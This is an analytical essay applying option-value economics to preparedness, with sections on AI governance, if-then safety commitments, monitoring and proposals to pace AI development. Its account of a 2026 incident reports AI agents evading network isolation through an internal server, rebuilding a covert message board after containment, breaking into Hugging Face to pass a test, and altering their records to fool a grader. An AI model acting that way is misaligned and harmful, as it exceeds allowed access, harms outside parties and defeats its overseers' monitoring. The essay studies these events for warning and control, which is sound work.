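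The firm also learns something by waiting. Otherwise, waiting would only postpone the $300 profit by a year and reduce its present value to $273. The information has to arrive whether or not the firm invests. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher assumed this in the 1974 paper that started much of this literature, and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls it "independent learning". The assumption is reasonable for the price of widgets, which will change regardless of what one firm does.

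In research, a firm learns by doing the work rather than by waiting. As Crouzet and Eberly (2026) point out in *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, a drug company finds out whether a drug works only by running the trials. In their model, a firm works toward a known payoff at an uncertain cost and can stop at any time. If the cost becomes clear only through the work, and there is no discounting, the firm should start as long as the expected cost is below (1 + σ²/2) times the payoff, where σ measures the uncertainty about the cost. With σ at 0.4, it should start a project that it expects to cost up to 8% more than the payoff. Greater uncertainty makes more projects worth starting, because the firm can continue after good news and stop after bad news.

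This may help explain why American companies cut research less than other investment in recessions. Crouzet and Eberly find that private investment in research and development since 1950 has a correlation of 0.45 with the business cycle, compared with 0.73 for equipment and buildings. Other economists have proposed different explanations for this gap, so it only weakly supports the theory.

Governments will find out which virus causes the next pandemic whatever they do, but they have to test a reserve factory to find out whether it works, as Emergent's plant showed. Waiting is also a slow way to learn how likely a pandemic is, because even a decade without one barely lowers the estimated arrival rate.

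The argument for waiting also assumes that the choice will still be available later. Pindyck acknowledges that some firms cannot wait, for example because a competitor is about to enter the market or a mineral lease is about to expire. He adds that irreversibility matters less to the decision when there is less time to delay. In the factory example, a 22% chance that a competitor takes over the market during the year reduces the value of waiting to $300, which eliminates the advantage of waiting.

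Della Seta, Gryglewicz and Kort (2013), in *Willingness to Wait Under Risk and Ambiguity*, model an opportunity that becomes more valuable at a rate μ per year but can vanish at any moment, at a rate λ per year. With a discount rate r, the investor should act once the opportunity is worth

β/(β − 1) times its cost, where β = (r + λ)/μ.

Suppose an investment's value grows by 3% a year and the discount rate is 4%. If the yearly risk of losing the opportunity is 1%, the investor should wait until the investment is worth 2.5 times its cost. At a risk of 5% the multiple falls to 1.5, and at 10% it is about 1.3. An air force that expects better aircraft designs every year has a good reason to wait, but that reason weakens quickly as war becomes more likely.

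They also tested people's willingness to wait in a laboratory game. Participants waited longer when the possible rates of loss were further apart, as the theory predicts, because they learned more from each period in which the opportunity survived. They also waited longer when they did not know the odds, although the theory predicts that people who dislike unknown odds will act sooner. A laboratory game differs greatly from defense planning, but the result suggests that people may be especially inclined to wait when they cannot quantify the danger.

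A short warning time weakens the case for waiting more than a competitor does. A competitor may or may not arrive before the firm learns the new price. With a threat, the news that settles whether to prepare is often the first sign of the threat itself, so the organization learns the answer just as the warning time begins. If the build time is longer than the warning time, the organization learns too late to prepare, and waiting for the news has no value.

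### Two kinds of option value

Economists use "option value" for two quantities, and confusing them makes waiting look better than it is. Arrow and Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. A government that builds a dam cannot restore the valley if it later learns that people valued it highly. The OECD describes their concept, quasi-option value, as "the value of information gained by delaying a decision" to do something irreversible. The other concept comes from finance, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck wrote the standard textbook on it.

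Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, shows how quasi-option value and the Dixit–Pindyck value are related. The first is the value of learning if the investor waits, and the second is the net value of waiting if the investor will learn.

In the factory example, a firm that waits is $114 better off if it learns the new price than if it does not ($386 against $273; differences are calculated before rounding), so the quasi-option value is $114. But the delay costs $27, because even a firm certain to build would get its profit a year later. Subtracting this leaves the $86 that Pindyck calculated.

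The quasi-option value of waiting is never negative, because free information never hurts someone who uses it well. But delay also brings losses, which have to be set against that value. For a threat, they include the expected harm from its arriving during the wait, which can be far larger than a year's interest.

Arrow and Fisher's example also differs from preparedness because doing nothing keeps the choice open, since a government that leaves the valley alone can still build the dam next year. A government that does not prepare for a pandemic can lose the ability to prevent most of the deaths, while one that prepares needlessly can close the plants and lose only money. Both the spending and the harm are irreversible, so until someone quantifies them, option value can support either preparing or waiting.

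### A small investment that keeps the choice open

Suppose a threat has a 50% chance of being real. Full preparation costs $10 million and averts a $40 million loss if the threat is real. An organization that waits will learn whether the threat is real, except that 10% of real threats strike before anyone finds out.

If the organization prepares now, it is ready even for an early strike. Preparing now costs 10 and has a 50% chance of averting a loss of 40, so its expected value is 0.5 × 40 − 10 = 10.

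If it waits, it spends nothing on a false threat. The chance that the threat is real and does not strike early is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. In that case the organization pays the 10 and starts work, and it finishes in time with probability s. Waiting is therefore worth

0.45 × (40s − 10).

| Chance that late preparation finishes in time | Value of waiting | Value of preparing now |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13.5 | 10 |
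| 75% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 10 |

In the top row, waiting is better for the same reason as in the factory example. It saves the 10 whenever the threat turns out to be false, which is worth 5 on average, but loses 1.5 to early strikes. Waiting is at least as good as preparing now only if the organization is at least 81% sure of finishing in time.

Suppose s is 50%, but the organization can spend 3 today on a starter investment that raises s to 100%. This could be a finished design, a permit that takes years to obtain, or a trained core team. The starter protects nobody by itself, so the organization still suffers the whole loss in an early strike, and it still pays the full 10 if the threat is real. Even so, the staged plan is worth 13.5 − 3 = 10.5, which is more than preparing now (10) or waiting without the starter (4.5).

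The starter works because it keeps the choice available until the information arrives. Paying the reservation fee in Li and colleagues' model does the same, as does buying a financial call option, which gives its holder the right to buy a share later at a fixed price.

The best plan depends on how likely the threat is to be real:

| Probability that the threat is real | Prepare now | Wait | Starter, then decide |
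|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −6 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| 30% | 2 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| 50% | 10 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| 70% | 18 | 6.3 | 15.9 |

Waiting is best when the probability of the threat is below about 17%, a starter investment is best from there to about 54%, and full preparation is best above that. So a starter investment is most useful when an organization takes a threat seriously but is far from sure of it.

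At a probability of 50%, the starter is clearly better than waiting but only slightly better than preparing in full now. If the starter raised the chance of finishing in time to 95% instead of 100%, or if 15% of real threats struck early instead of 10%, preparing in full now would be slightly better. The example also assumes that the organization learns for certain whether the threat is real. Evidence is often ambiguous, as the encryption warnings of December 2026 were, and this makes the starter and waiting less attractive because both depend on learning.

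### When long build times reverse the rule

In the standard theory, more uncertainty gives a firm more reason to delay investing. Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange showed in 1996 that a long build time can weaken or reverse this effect. They assumed that a project takes a fixed time to complete and that the firm can abandon it along the way. The finance magazine CFO explained the reasoning in 2013 using housebuilding. If house prices rise sharply, only the builders who started years earlier have anything to sell, and if prices collapse, a builder can limit the loss by shelving the project.

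Suppose a builder pays $20,000 for groundwork now and $80,000 to finish the house in two years. If the house will certainly sell for $100,000, the builder breaks even. If it will sell for either $60,000 or $140,000, with equal probability, the builder finishes it only in the good case. The expected profit, ignoring interest, is then 0.5 × 60,000 − 20,000 = $10,000, so greater uncertainty has made it worthwhile to start. A competitor who waits to see prices rise will not have a house to sell until two years later, when the boom may be over.

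*Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) simplified the Bar-Ilan and Strange model enough to solve it exactly. With a short build time, uncertainty discourages investment as usual. With a long enough build time, rising uncertainty at first raises the profit level a firm requires before starting, then lowers it. The longer the build time, the wider the range in which more uncertainty encourages the firm to start.

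The effect is not always large. In *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000) studied a firm like an electric utility, which pays a penalty whenever it cannot meet demand. This resembles preparedness more closely than housebuilding does. When a plant took one year to build, greater uncertainty about demand made the utility wait longer and then build a larger plant. When it took eight years, greater uncertainty had much less effect, and with plausible figures it made the utility build slightly sooner and smaller. A planner with an eight-year build time has little to gain from waiting, because what she learns this year is of little help in predicting demand when the plant opens.

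Results also depend on how a model represents the build time. As Jeon and Nishihara (2025) note in *Certainty equivalent and uncertainty premium of time-to-build*, slow construction leads to more delay in an early model by Saman Majd and Pindyck, which limits how fast a firm can spend. In a later model by Bar-Ilan and Strange, the project has two stages, and a firm that can suspend work between them may invest in one stage at a time, much like the starter plan.

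Data on ordinary companies mostly support the standard rule that uncertainty discourages investment. CFO describes a study of 672 British manufacturers from 1972 to 1991, by Nick Bloom, Stephen Bond and John Van Reenen, in which firms invested less as uncertainty rose. In a study of 3,965 American firms by Luke Stein and Elizabeth Stone, a rise of ten percentage points in uncertainty reduced investment by one percentage point. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (1996) also found a negative effect among US manufacturers. The reversal, in which uncertainty encourages investment, is therefore an exception. It requires a long build time, a chance to stop partway, and large gains for whoever is ready first. Most business investments do not meet all three conditions, but preparations for sudden threats often do.

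Jeon and Nishihara show that a firm should start a project sooner when the build time is uncertain than when it is fixed at the same average, because finishing early adds more present value than finishing late by the same amount takes away. The same mathematics applies to preparation that begins before the alarm. If a threat arrives at a constant rate of 5% a year, a six-year project has a 74% chance of being finished before the threat arrives, while a project equally likely to take two or ten years has a 76% chance.

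An uncertain build time is often a serious problem when building starts after the alarm. If the response window is seven months, a project that takes six months always finishes in time, but one that is equally likely to take two or ten months finishes too late half the time. A planner who must prepare after the alarm should therefore pay for a predictable build time as well as a short one.

### Radical optionality

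The same reasoning has become a strategy for governing AI. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now while rapidly building their ability to regulate it later. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization. Their essay, published in April, rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI, meaning AI with effects at least comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution, will arrive within ten years.
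2. Nobody knows much about what it will be able to do, what its benefits and risks will be, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology exists.

The fourth assumption concerns how long preparation takes. Winter and Bullock write that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing lawful powers all take years. If governments start only when the risks are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response.

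They argue for holding back on rules because governments predict technology badly and find rules hard to change. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models a law covers, since an agency can update a definition faster than a legislature can.

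Most of their other proposals are ways to gather information. They want AI companies to publish their safety policies and report more sensitive details privately to the government, with auditors checking both. They also want legal protection for employees who report serious dangers, even when no law has been broken. Governments would test advanced models themselves, share the results with allies, and set voluntary security standards to help companies protect their models from theft. They propose building up staff through better pay, faster hiring and a reserve corps of private-sector experts the government could call on in an emergency. Finally, they want Congress not to override state AI laws until it has decided what federal policy should be.

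The reporting rules and tests give the government information about unreleased models, which it would not learn much about just by waiting. Hiring and legal preparation keep the choice open once the government has that information. Restrictive rules are the large, hard-to-reverse investment that it postpones. The strategy is a version of the starter plan and makes sense under similar conditions.

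The first of four objections that Winter and Bullock answer is that an agency with more power to regulate will find more reasons to use it. They reply that elected officials can supervise the agency, and that most of their proposed measures provide information and staff, not new powers to restrict companies. In a shorter article in July, Bullock (2026) conceded he could not promise that nobody would abuse the new authorities, but he expected companies to prefer a competent regulator if the public suddenly demanded action.

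Another objection is that flexible rules shift decisions from elected legislatures to agencies. Winter and Bullock accept that this is a real drawback, but they think an unprepared government is worse for democracy, because in a crisis it may see no alternative to taking over AI development in a rushed and secretive national project.

Critics also worry that a government could use its new capacity to entrench itself or punish opponents. Winter and Bullock leave expanded emergency powers out of their proposals for this reason. They cite a dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic in which they think the government appeared to be misusing powers it might need in a real emergency. They suggest requiring governments to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. The risk of abuse seems the hardest objection to answer, because skilled staff and detailed knowledge of AI companies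 would also be useful to a bad government.

Winter and Bullock note that the main proposals for private oversight, which some people think would be enough on its own, still need a capable public office to license and supervise the private regulators. A group of companies can agree on good standards, but it cannot make an unwilling company follow them.

The replies are mostly reasonable, but the "radical" part of the proposal goes too far. Winter and Bullock want governments to put "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" into keeping options open. They argue that, given the stakes, even a 5% chance of benefit would justify this. Whether it would depends on the size of the benefit as well as its probability. In the numerical example, the starter was worth up to 9 compared with waiting, but no more than 3.5 once full preparation was also an option. Larger stakes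 raise these limits but do not remove them. Skilled people are also scarce, so an agency that hires an expert to sit in reserve may leave one fewer person doing safety research.

A starter investment also gives no protection against a threat that strikes early. Anyone who thinks dangerous AI could arrive before governments have learned much more has a good reason to want binding rules now, just as a higher chance of an early strike favored full preparation in the example. Winter and Bullock reply that their measures deserve support even from people with this view, because stricter ones have no realistic chance of becoming law soon. This argument will weaken if stricter measures become more politically feasible.

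Officials who have the capacity to respond must still decide when to use it, which one reader of Bullock's article called the harder problem. An agreed trigger can help, but officials have to choose it before they know exactly what the danger looks like.

### Are programs easier to stop than to start?

People who favor starting early often argue that a program is easier to stop than to start, so an organization in doubt should begin. Others think stopping is harder, because the people who earn their living from a program will defend it, and outsiders may not know enough to challenge them.

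Evidence from construction gives some support to both. Jeon and Nishihara cite a study by Glancy and colleagues of US commercial building projects. Developers abandoned about a third of the projects during planning but completed more than 99% of those that reached construction. Stopping appears to be easy during planning.

A high completion rate can result from sound decisions, so it does not show that developers were trapped. If the firm in Pindyck's example had spent $400 on a half-built factory when the price fell, it would still be right to spend the other $400, because the finished factory would be worth $550. The firm would lose money on the project, but less than if it stopped. A program can therefore become hard to stop for good or bad reasons, and in either case the time to reconsider it is before the large spending begins.

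Emergency preparations have usually been too easy to stop, as with the American mask stockpile after 2009. Restarting them can also be slow, as Britain found after it dropped the Ten-Year Rule.

Laws are harder to undo. Winter and Bullock describe regulation as "stickier" than people expect and note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a mistaken statute could stay in force for a long time. But one of the light measures they favor was a rule proposed by the Biden administration, which would have required about five AI companies to each send the government what amounted to an email every few months. Officials abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on, and a statute would probably have lasted longer.

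So the claim is too general, because a yearly budget line or an executive order is easy to stop, while a statute or a half-finished building is not. The starter plan is worth less if the program is hard to stop or likely to lapse. If the organization could never stop the program after the threat proved false, it would waste another 10 half the time, and the plan's value would fall from 10.5 to 5.5. That is worse than preparing in full now but still better than waiting. If the starter lapsed before it was needed, the 3 would be wasted, and late preparation would again have only a 50% chance of finishing in time. A two-thirds chance of such a lapse would make the starter plan no better than waiting.

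The remedies for these two failures conflict, because an end date makes a program easier to stop while a long commitment protects it from lapsing. An organization can use both by funding the small first stage for many years and requiring a new decision before the expensive stage.

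## Warning: seeing the threat earlier, agreeing triggers and buying time

Any plan that postpones its expensive stage depends on somebody noticing the danger while there is still time to act. An organization can often gain more time by detecting the threat sooner, deciding faster, or slowing the threat down.

Suppose an outbreak doubles every five days, officials notice it at 1,000 cases, and containment stops working at 8,000. That leaves three doublings, or 15 days. If officials take ten days to decide what to do, they have five left to contain it. Deciding in three days would give them seven more. Noticing the outbreak at 125 cases would add three doublings, or 15 days. Restrictions that stretched the doubling time to ten days would turn the original 15 days into 30, and restrictions combined with early detection would give 60.

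Earlier detection usually means weaker evidence, so officials who want the extra days have to act on alarms that will often be false.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

An organization should respond to an alarm when

(probability that the threat is real, given the alarm) × (loss the response would avert) > (cost of responding).

The probability that an alarm is real is often lower than people expect. Suppose a threat is present in 1% of weeks, and a monitoring system raises the alarm in 90% of those weeks but also in 5% of the weeks without a threat. Over 10,000 weeks, the system raises 90 alarms in the 100 weeks with a threat and 495 in the 9,900 weeks without one. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are real.

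At 15%, a response is worth making if it costs less than 15% of the loss it would avert. That condition favors cheap responses, as these invented figures show:

| Response | Cost | Loss averted if the threat is real | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send experts to check | $0.1 million | $5 million | 2% |
| Suspend the riskiest activity | $2 million | $20 million | 10% |
| Shut everything down | $40 million | $100 million | 40% |

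One alarm justifies sending experts and suspending the riskiest activity, but it takes a second alarm from an independent source to justify a shutdown. An alarm is 18 times as likely when the threat is present (90% against 5%), so each independent alarm multiplies the odds of a threat by 18, and two raise its probability to 77%. If the suspension is already in place, a shutdown averts only another $80 million and is justified only if the threat is at least 50% likely, which it still is after two alarms. However, two alarms from the same faulty sensor are little better evidence than one.

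Waiting for the second alarm also has a drawback, because the later the response starts, the less harm it averts. Suspending an activity helps partly because it slows the danger while better evidence arrives.

Reducing false alarms generally raises an alarm's credibility more than catching the last few real threats does. In the example, cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% raises the probability that an alarm is real from 15% to 48%, while perfect detection raises it only to 17%. When a threat is very rare, almost all alarms are false. If the threat is present in one week in 10,000, the probability that the original alarm is real is only 0.2%.

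A week without an alarm is also evidence, and lowers the probability of the threat from 1% to about 0.1%. If the threat can hide, so that the system catches only half of real cases, the probability falls only to about 0.5%.

### Triggers agreed in advance

Decisions in an emergency are slow because people have to argue about the evidence and the response at the same time. They can settle much of this beforehand by agreeing on a trigger, an observation that starts a particular response.

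AI companies have adopted triggers called "if-then commitments," under which a company takes certain safety measures if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous capability. As Mengesha and colleagues explain, such a commitment specifies who acts and how, without anyone having to predict when. One example is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on severe risks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had committed under this framework to pause development of a model that reached the "Critical" level of risk, to allow time for further safeguards.

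The threshold has to be low enough to leave time for the response. Suppose safeguards take four months to build, but models are improving fast enough to go from the threshold to real danger in two months. A company that starts building the safeguards when a model reaches the threshold will have to pause for two months. It can avoid the pause by setting the threshold lower or by starting on the safeguards before any model reaches it.

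Mengesha and colleagues point out several weaknesses in the current commitments. Published thresholds differ substantially between companies, and disagreement over where a threshold lies can block joint action, as it has in climate negotiations. There is also no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed a threshold. The developer usually runs and interprets the tests, and has a commercial reason to prefer some results.

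The most serious weakness is that a company can rewrite a voluntary commitment when it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them, but it rolled this back in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Its argument concerned a single developer pausing, which is a reasonable worry because a careful company that stops alone may fall behind less careful ones. But Anthropic knew about its competitors when it made the promise, and a trigger is of little use if a company drops it under the pressure it was meant to withstand.

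Publishing a commitment at least lets outsiders see when a company abandons it. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to have the power to harmonize, verify and enforce companies' commitments. A government with those powers would also have to decide in advance which of its own officials would act.

### Indications and warning for loss of control

Military intelligence analysts use a method called indications and warning. They list the steps an enemy would probably take before attacking, such as moving fuel forward or canceling leave, and then watch for them. Any one step may have an innocent explanation, but several together are less likely to.

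The same approach could give warning that people are losing control of AI systems. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control inside an AI company as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop what AI systems are doing to the company's code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm. A control can therefore fail by being too slow, even if it works as designed.

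Carlucci and colleagues applied three methods for analyzing hazards, used in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, to an imaginary AI company whose models write its code. They based the company on published safety policies, regulations and research. These sources described monitoring and access controls in some detail but were much vaguer about who acts on the results. They named nobody with the authority to pause or restrict AI systems, and nobody responsible for reporting incidents. They identified one decision-maker who could expand a model's deployment, but none who could reduce it. Companies may have assigned these roles without announcing it, but outsiders can't rely on a warning system unless they know who receives the warnings.

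One of the three methods examines how ordinary work can gradually weaken safeguards. For example, reviewers may start to trust AI-written code and check it less carefully. There may be no single alarming event for planners to notice, so Carlucci and colleagues want companies to track whether their controls still work over time.

They also note that there has never been a catastrophic loss of control, so there is no historical base rate to use in the alarm rule. A company can still use the cost of a precaution to work out how likely the danger must be to justify it, as planners can for antiviral stockpiles. A precaution that costs 1% of the loss it would avert is worthwhile if the danger is more than 1% likely.

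With enough records of smaller incidents, analysts could estimate how often a given warning sign comes before a serious incident and how often it is a false alarm. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, has documented dozens of cases of misbehavior by AI agents across the major companies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst, ideally with independent researchers.

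### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI, working without human direction, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report describe what happened.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could download software packages from an internal server. They used that server as a message board and exploited its flaws to get online. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for ways to pass their test. METR's review, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged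 more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

OpenAI had several earlier signs of trouble:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | Did not escalate it effectively; the leaders handling the July alert were unaware of its significance |
| 27 June | An alert showed agents scanning the internal network, and responders found the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
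| 5 July | An alert followed the server's failure, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control | Took the server offline, canceled the agents' credentials and closed known routes; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual use of the server's credentials | Stopped the tests and linked them to the break-in the next day |

Agents had built a new message board by 8 July, a day after the tests resumed. Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own models were responsible.

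OpenAI had a good deal of warning, since the first sign came more than six weeks before the break-in and the June alert came two weeks before. Its main failure came between noticing the signs and deciding what to do about them.

The on-call staff had some excuse. A hacking test produces suspicious activity by design, so a network scan during one is weak evidence of anything worse. But stopping a test costs little. Suppose a delay of a few days would have cost $100,000 and a break-in $10 million. Stopping would then have been worthwhile if the probability of a break-in was above 1%. By 27 June responders knew that agents were communicating through a server that was never supposed to carry their messages, which should have been enough reason to stop. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response.

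The response on 5 July was much stronger, but it did not last because it dealt with the routes the agents had used and left their behavior unchanged. Agents still stuck on the same kind of task found another route. In the alarm rule's terms, the response averted little of the loss.

Better monitoring would have helped too. OpenAI already used automated systems to read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it was not running them on the tests involved. It estimates that the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate probably benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI had expanded the monitoring after the incident. Even if it is right, that is much less warning than the six weeks anyone would have had by acting on the observation in May.

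### What OpenAI and Hugging Face changed

OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all evaluations that give its more capable models access to tools, and for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

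The company also now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Under the new rule, staff pause if they are uncertain, which makes sense when a short pause does little harm. OpenAI is writing down which behaviors require escalation and who can stop a run or approve restarting it, details that Carlucci and colleagues could not find in the published policies.

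An hour may still be too long. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 events in the attacker's log, or about 240 an hour if spread over three days. OpenAI is working on systems that would automatically end a test if staff did not respond quickly, and eventually on fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. Automatic shutdown removes the delay while people decide, but every false alarm interrupts somebody's work, so its designers will be under pressure to make it less sensitive.

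Hugging Face now alerts a member of staff within minutes of a serious signal on any day of the week. When its staff asked commercial AI models to analyze the attack, the models' safety filters blocked the requests for containing real attack code. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model they could run themselves, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check such a model before they need it.

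An if-then commitment was tested in practice in August. On 7 August OpenAI determined from preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold later that month. Fortune reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns.

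This is encouraging evidence that a company will sometimes act on a commitment before the danger is certain. It isn't conclusive, because the break-in gave OpenAI a separate reason to pause. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but later described them as a response to both the incident and Astra. OpenAI also plans to revise the Preparedness Framework, which it says is to cover more of the training process. Outsiders will be able to check whether the revised version keeps the commitment to pause.

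OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", but future warnings may be harder to notice. The technical report describes models trying to erase or alter their own records to fool the automatic grader. Investigators could find this because the models discussed it openly in their written reasoning. If agents also hid their intentions from people, investigators would detect a smaller share of incidents, and a month with no detected incidents would be much weaker evidence of safety.

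### Proposals to buy time

If detection and decisions can't be sped up enough, the remaining option is to slow the threat. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In this kind of development, AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

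*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argued that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Amodei was worried partly because progress had accelerated sharply since about the summer. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation, including risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside companies with access like that of employees. The most novel is a "speed limit" that would require a company that has trained a much stronger model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next.

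Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. It is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

How much time a fixed wait buys depends on how fast development would otherwise go:

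| Time to build each new model | Added by a 14-day wait | Added by a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8% | 49% |
| 3 months | 15% | 99% |
| 1 month | 47% | 300% |

The wait has a modest effect if AI development is slow and a large one if AI greatly speeds up its own development. If each new model depended on help from the last, a 90-day wait would limit a company to about four new models a year. These figures are upper limits on the wait's effect, because researchers could keep working with the previous model in the meantime. A company would also have some room to argue about which models counted as much stronger, and without evaluators on site, outsiders could hardly check how it used a model internally.

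Some critics, including the mathematician Olle Häggström, think the proposal is far too weak. Häggström had compared Amodei's September position to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 km/h, when the driver should stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revised the 50 km/h to 85 after seeing the 14-day figure. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that AI would reach a decisive level of capability six model generations after it starts improving itself. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, which is much more useful.

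Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks even 18 months would be too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States could not safely slow down for long enough by itself. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

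Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and he thinks companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the claim about safety more than he argues for it. Amodei also emphasizes that other people would die if a slowdown postponed medical advances. His own father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

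People who want less regulation also oppose the plan. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic and presents the plan as Amodei asking the government to impose his own rules on his competitors. Amodei acknowledges that his earlier support for regulation brought accusations of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to benefit one's own company. That suspicion is healthy, though a wait that applies only to frontier models would burden the leading companies most, including Anthropic.

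Much of the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland is about build time. If researchers could make much more capable AI safe with another year of work, waits of 60 to 90 days might provide most of what they need. If the work will take a decade, the waits would barely help, and an international agreement would be necessary, though hard to get. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, avoids choosing a number. She thinks pacing should mean that companies give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That is a better principle than a fixed number of days, but it is much harder to enforce, because somebody has to decide when a company has met the standard. A fixed wait is crude but easier to check, and any longer slowdown would need the same inspectors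 and reporting rules.

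## Models of when to spend on AI safety

A donor who thinks dangerous AI could arrive in three years or in thirty can spend a million dollars on safety research now, spend it on recruiting and training people who will do more research later, or invest it until the danger is closer. Researchers have been modeling this choice since 2014. The early models are about philanthropists, and the latest, from the fall of 2026, are about how AI companies should use their computing power. In all of them, the answer depends on how much protection a given amount of work provides, which nobody has measured.

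### Research now, or recruit first

Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, set out five considerations that make an hour of work worth more at some times than at others. (Existential risks are threats of human extinction or of a similarly permanent disaster.)

| Consideration | Why timing matters | Favors working |
|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | People see distant threats poorly and may work on the wrong thing | Later |
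| Course setting | A change of direction pays off for longer if it comes early | Earlier |
| Self-improvement | Skills and better organization last for years | Earlier |
| Growth | Invested money earns returns, and recruits bring in more recruits | Earlier |
| Serial depth | Some steps have to follow one another | Earlier |

Nearsightedness mainly affects specific research. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that the approach was wrong, that other researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Ord thought it plausible that such research was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later. Nearsightedness affects money, skills and political influence much less because people can redirect them.

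Ord also suggested that an hour of recruiting could produce a hundred extra hours of work later. That would require the movement to grow by about 20% a year for 25 years, and he expected growth to level off once it had reached the people easiest to interest. He was least sure about serial depth, the need to do some work in sequence, because the business examples he knew involved a couple of years at most.

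Surveys at the time put the median date for roughly human-level AI at 2040 or 2050. Ord therefore wanted more course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, with most direct research in later decades. He made an exception for early research that would show whether the risk was credible, win academic respect or help attract people. One reader replied that a movement that only talks about doing research will attract people who like to talk about research.

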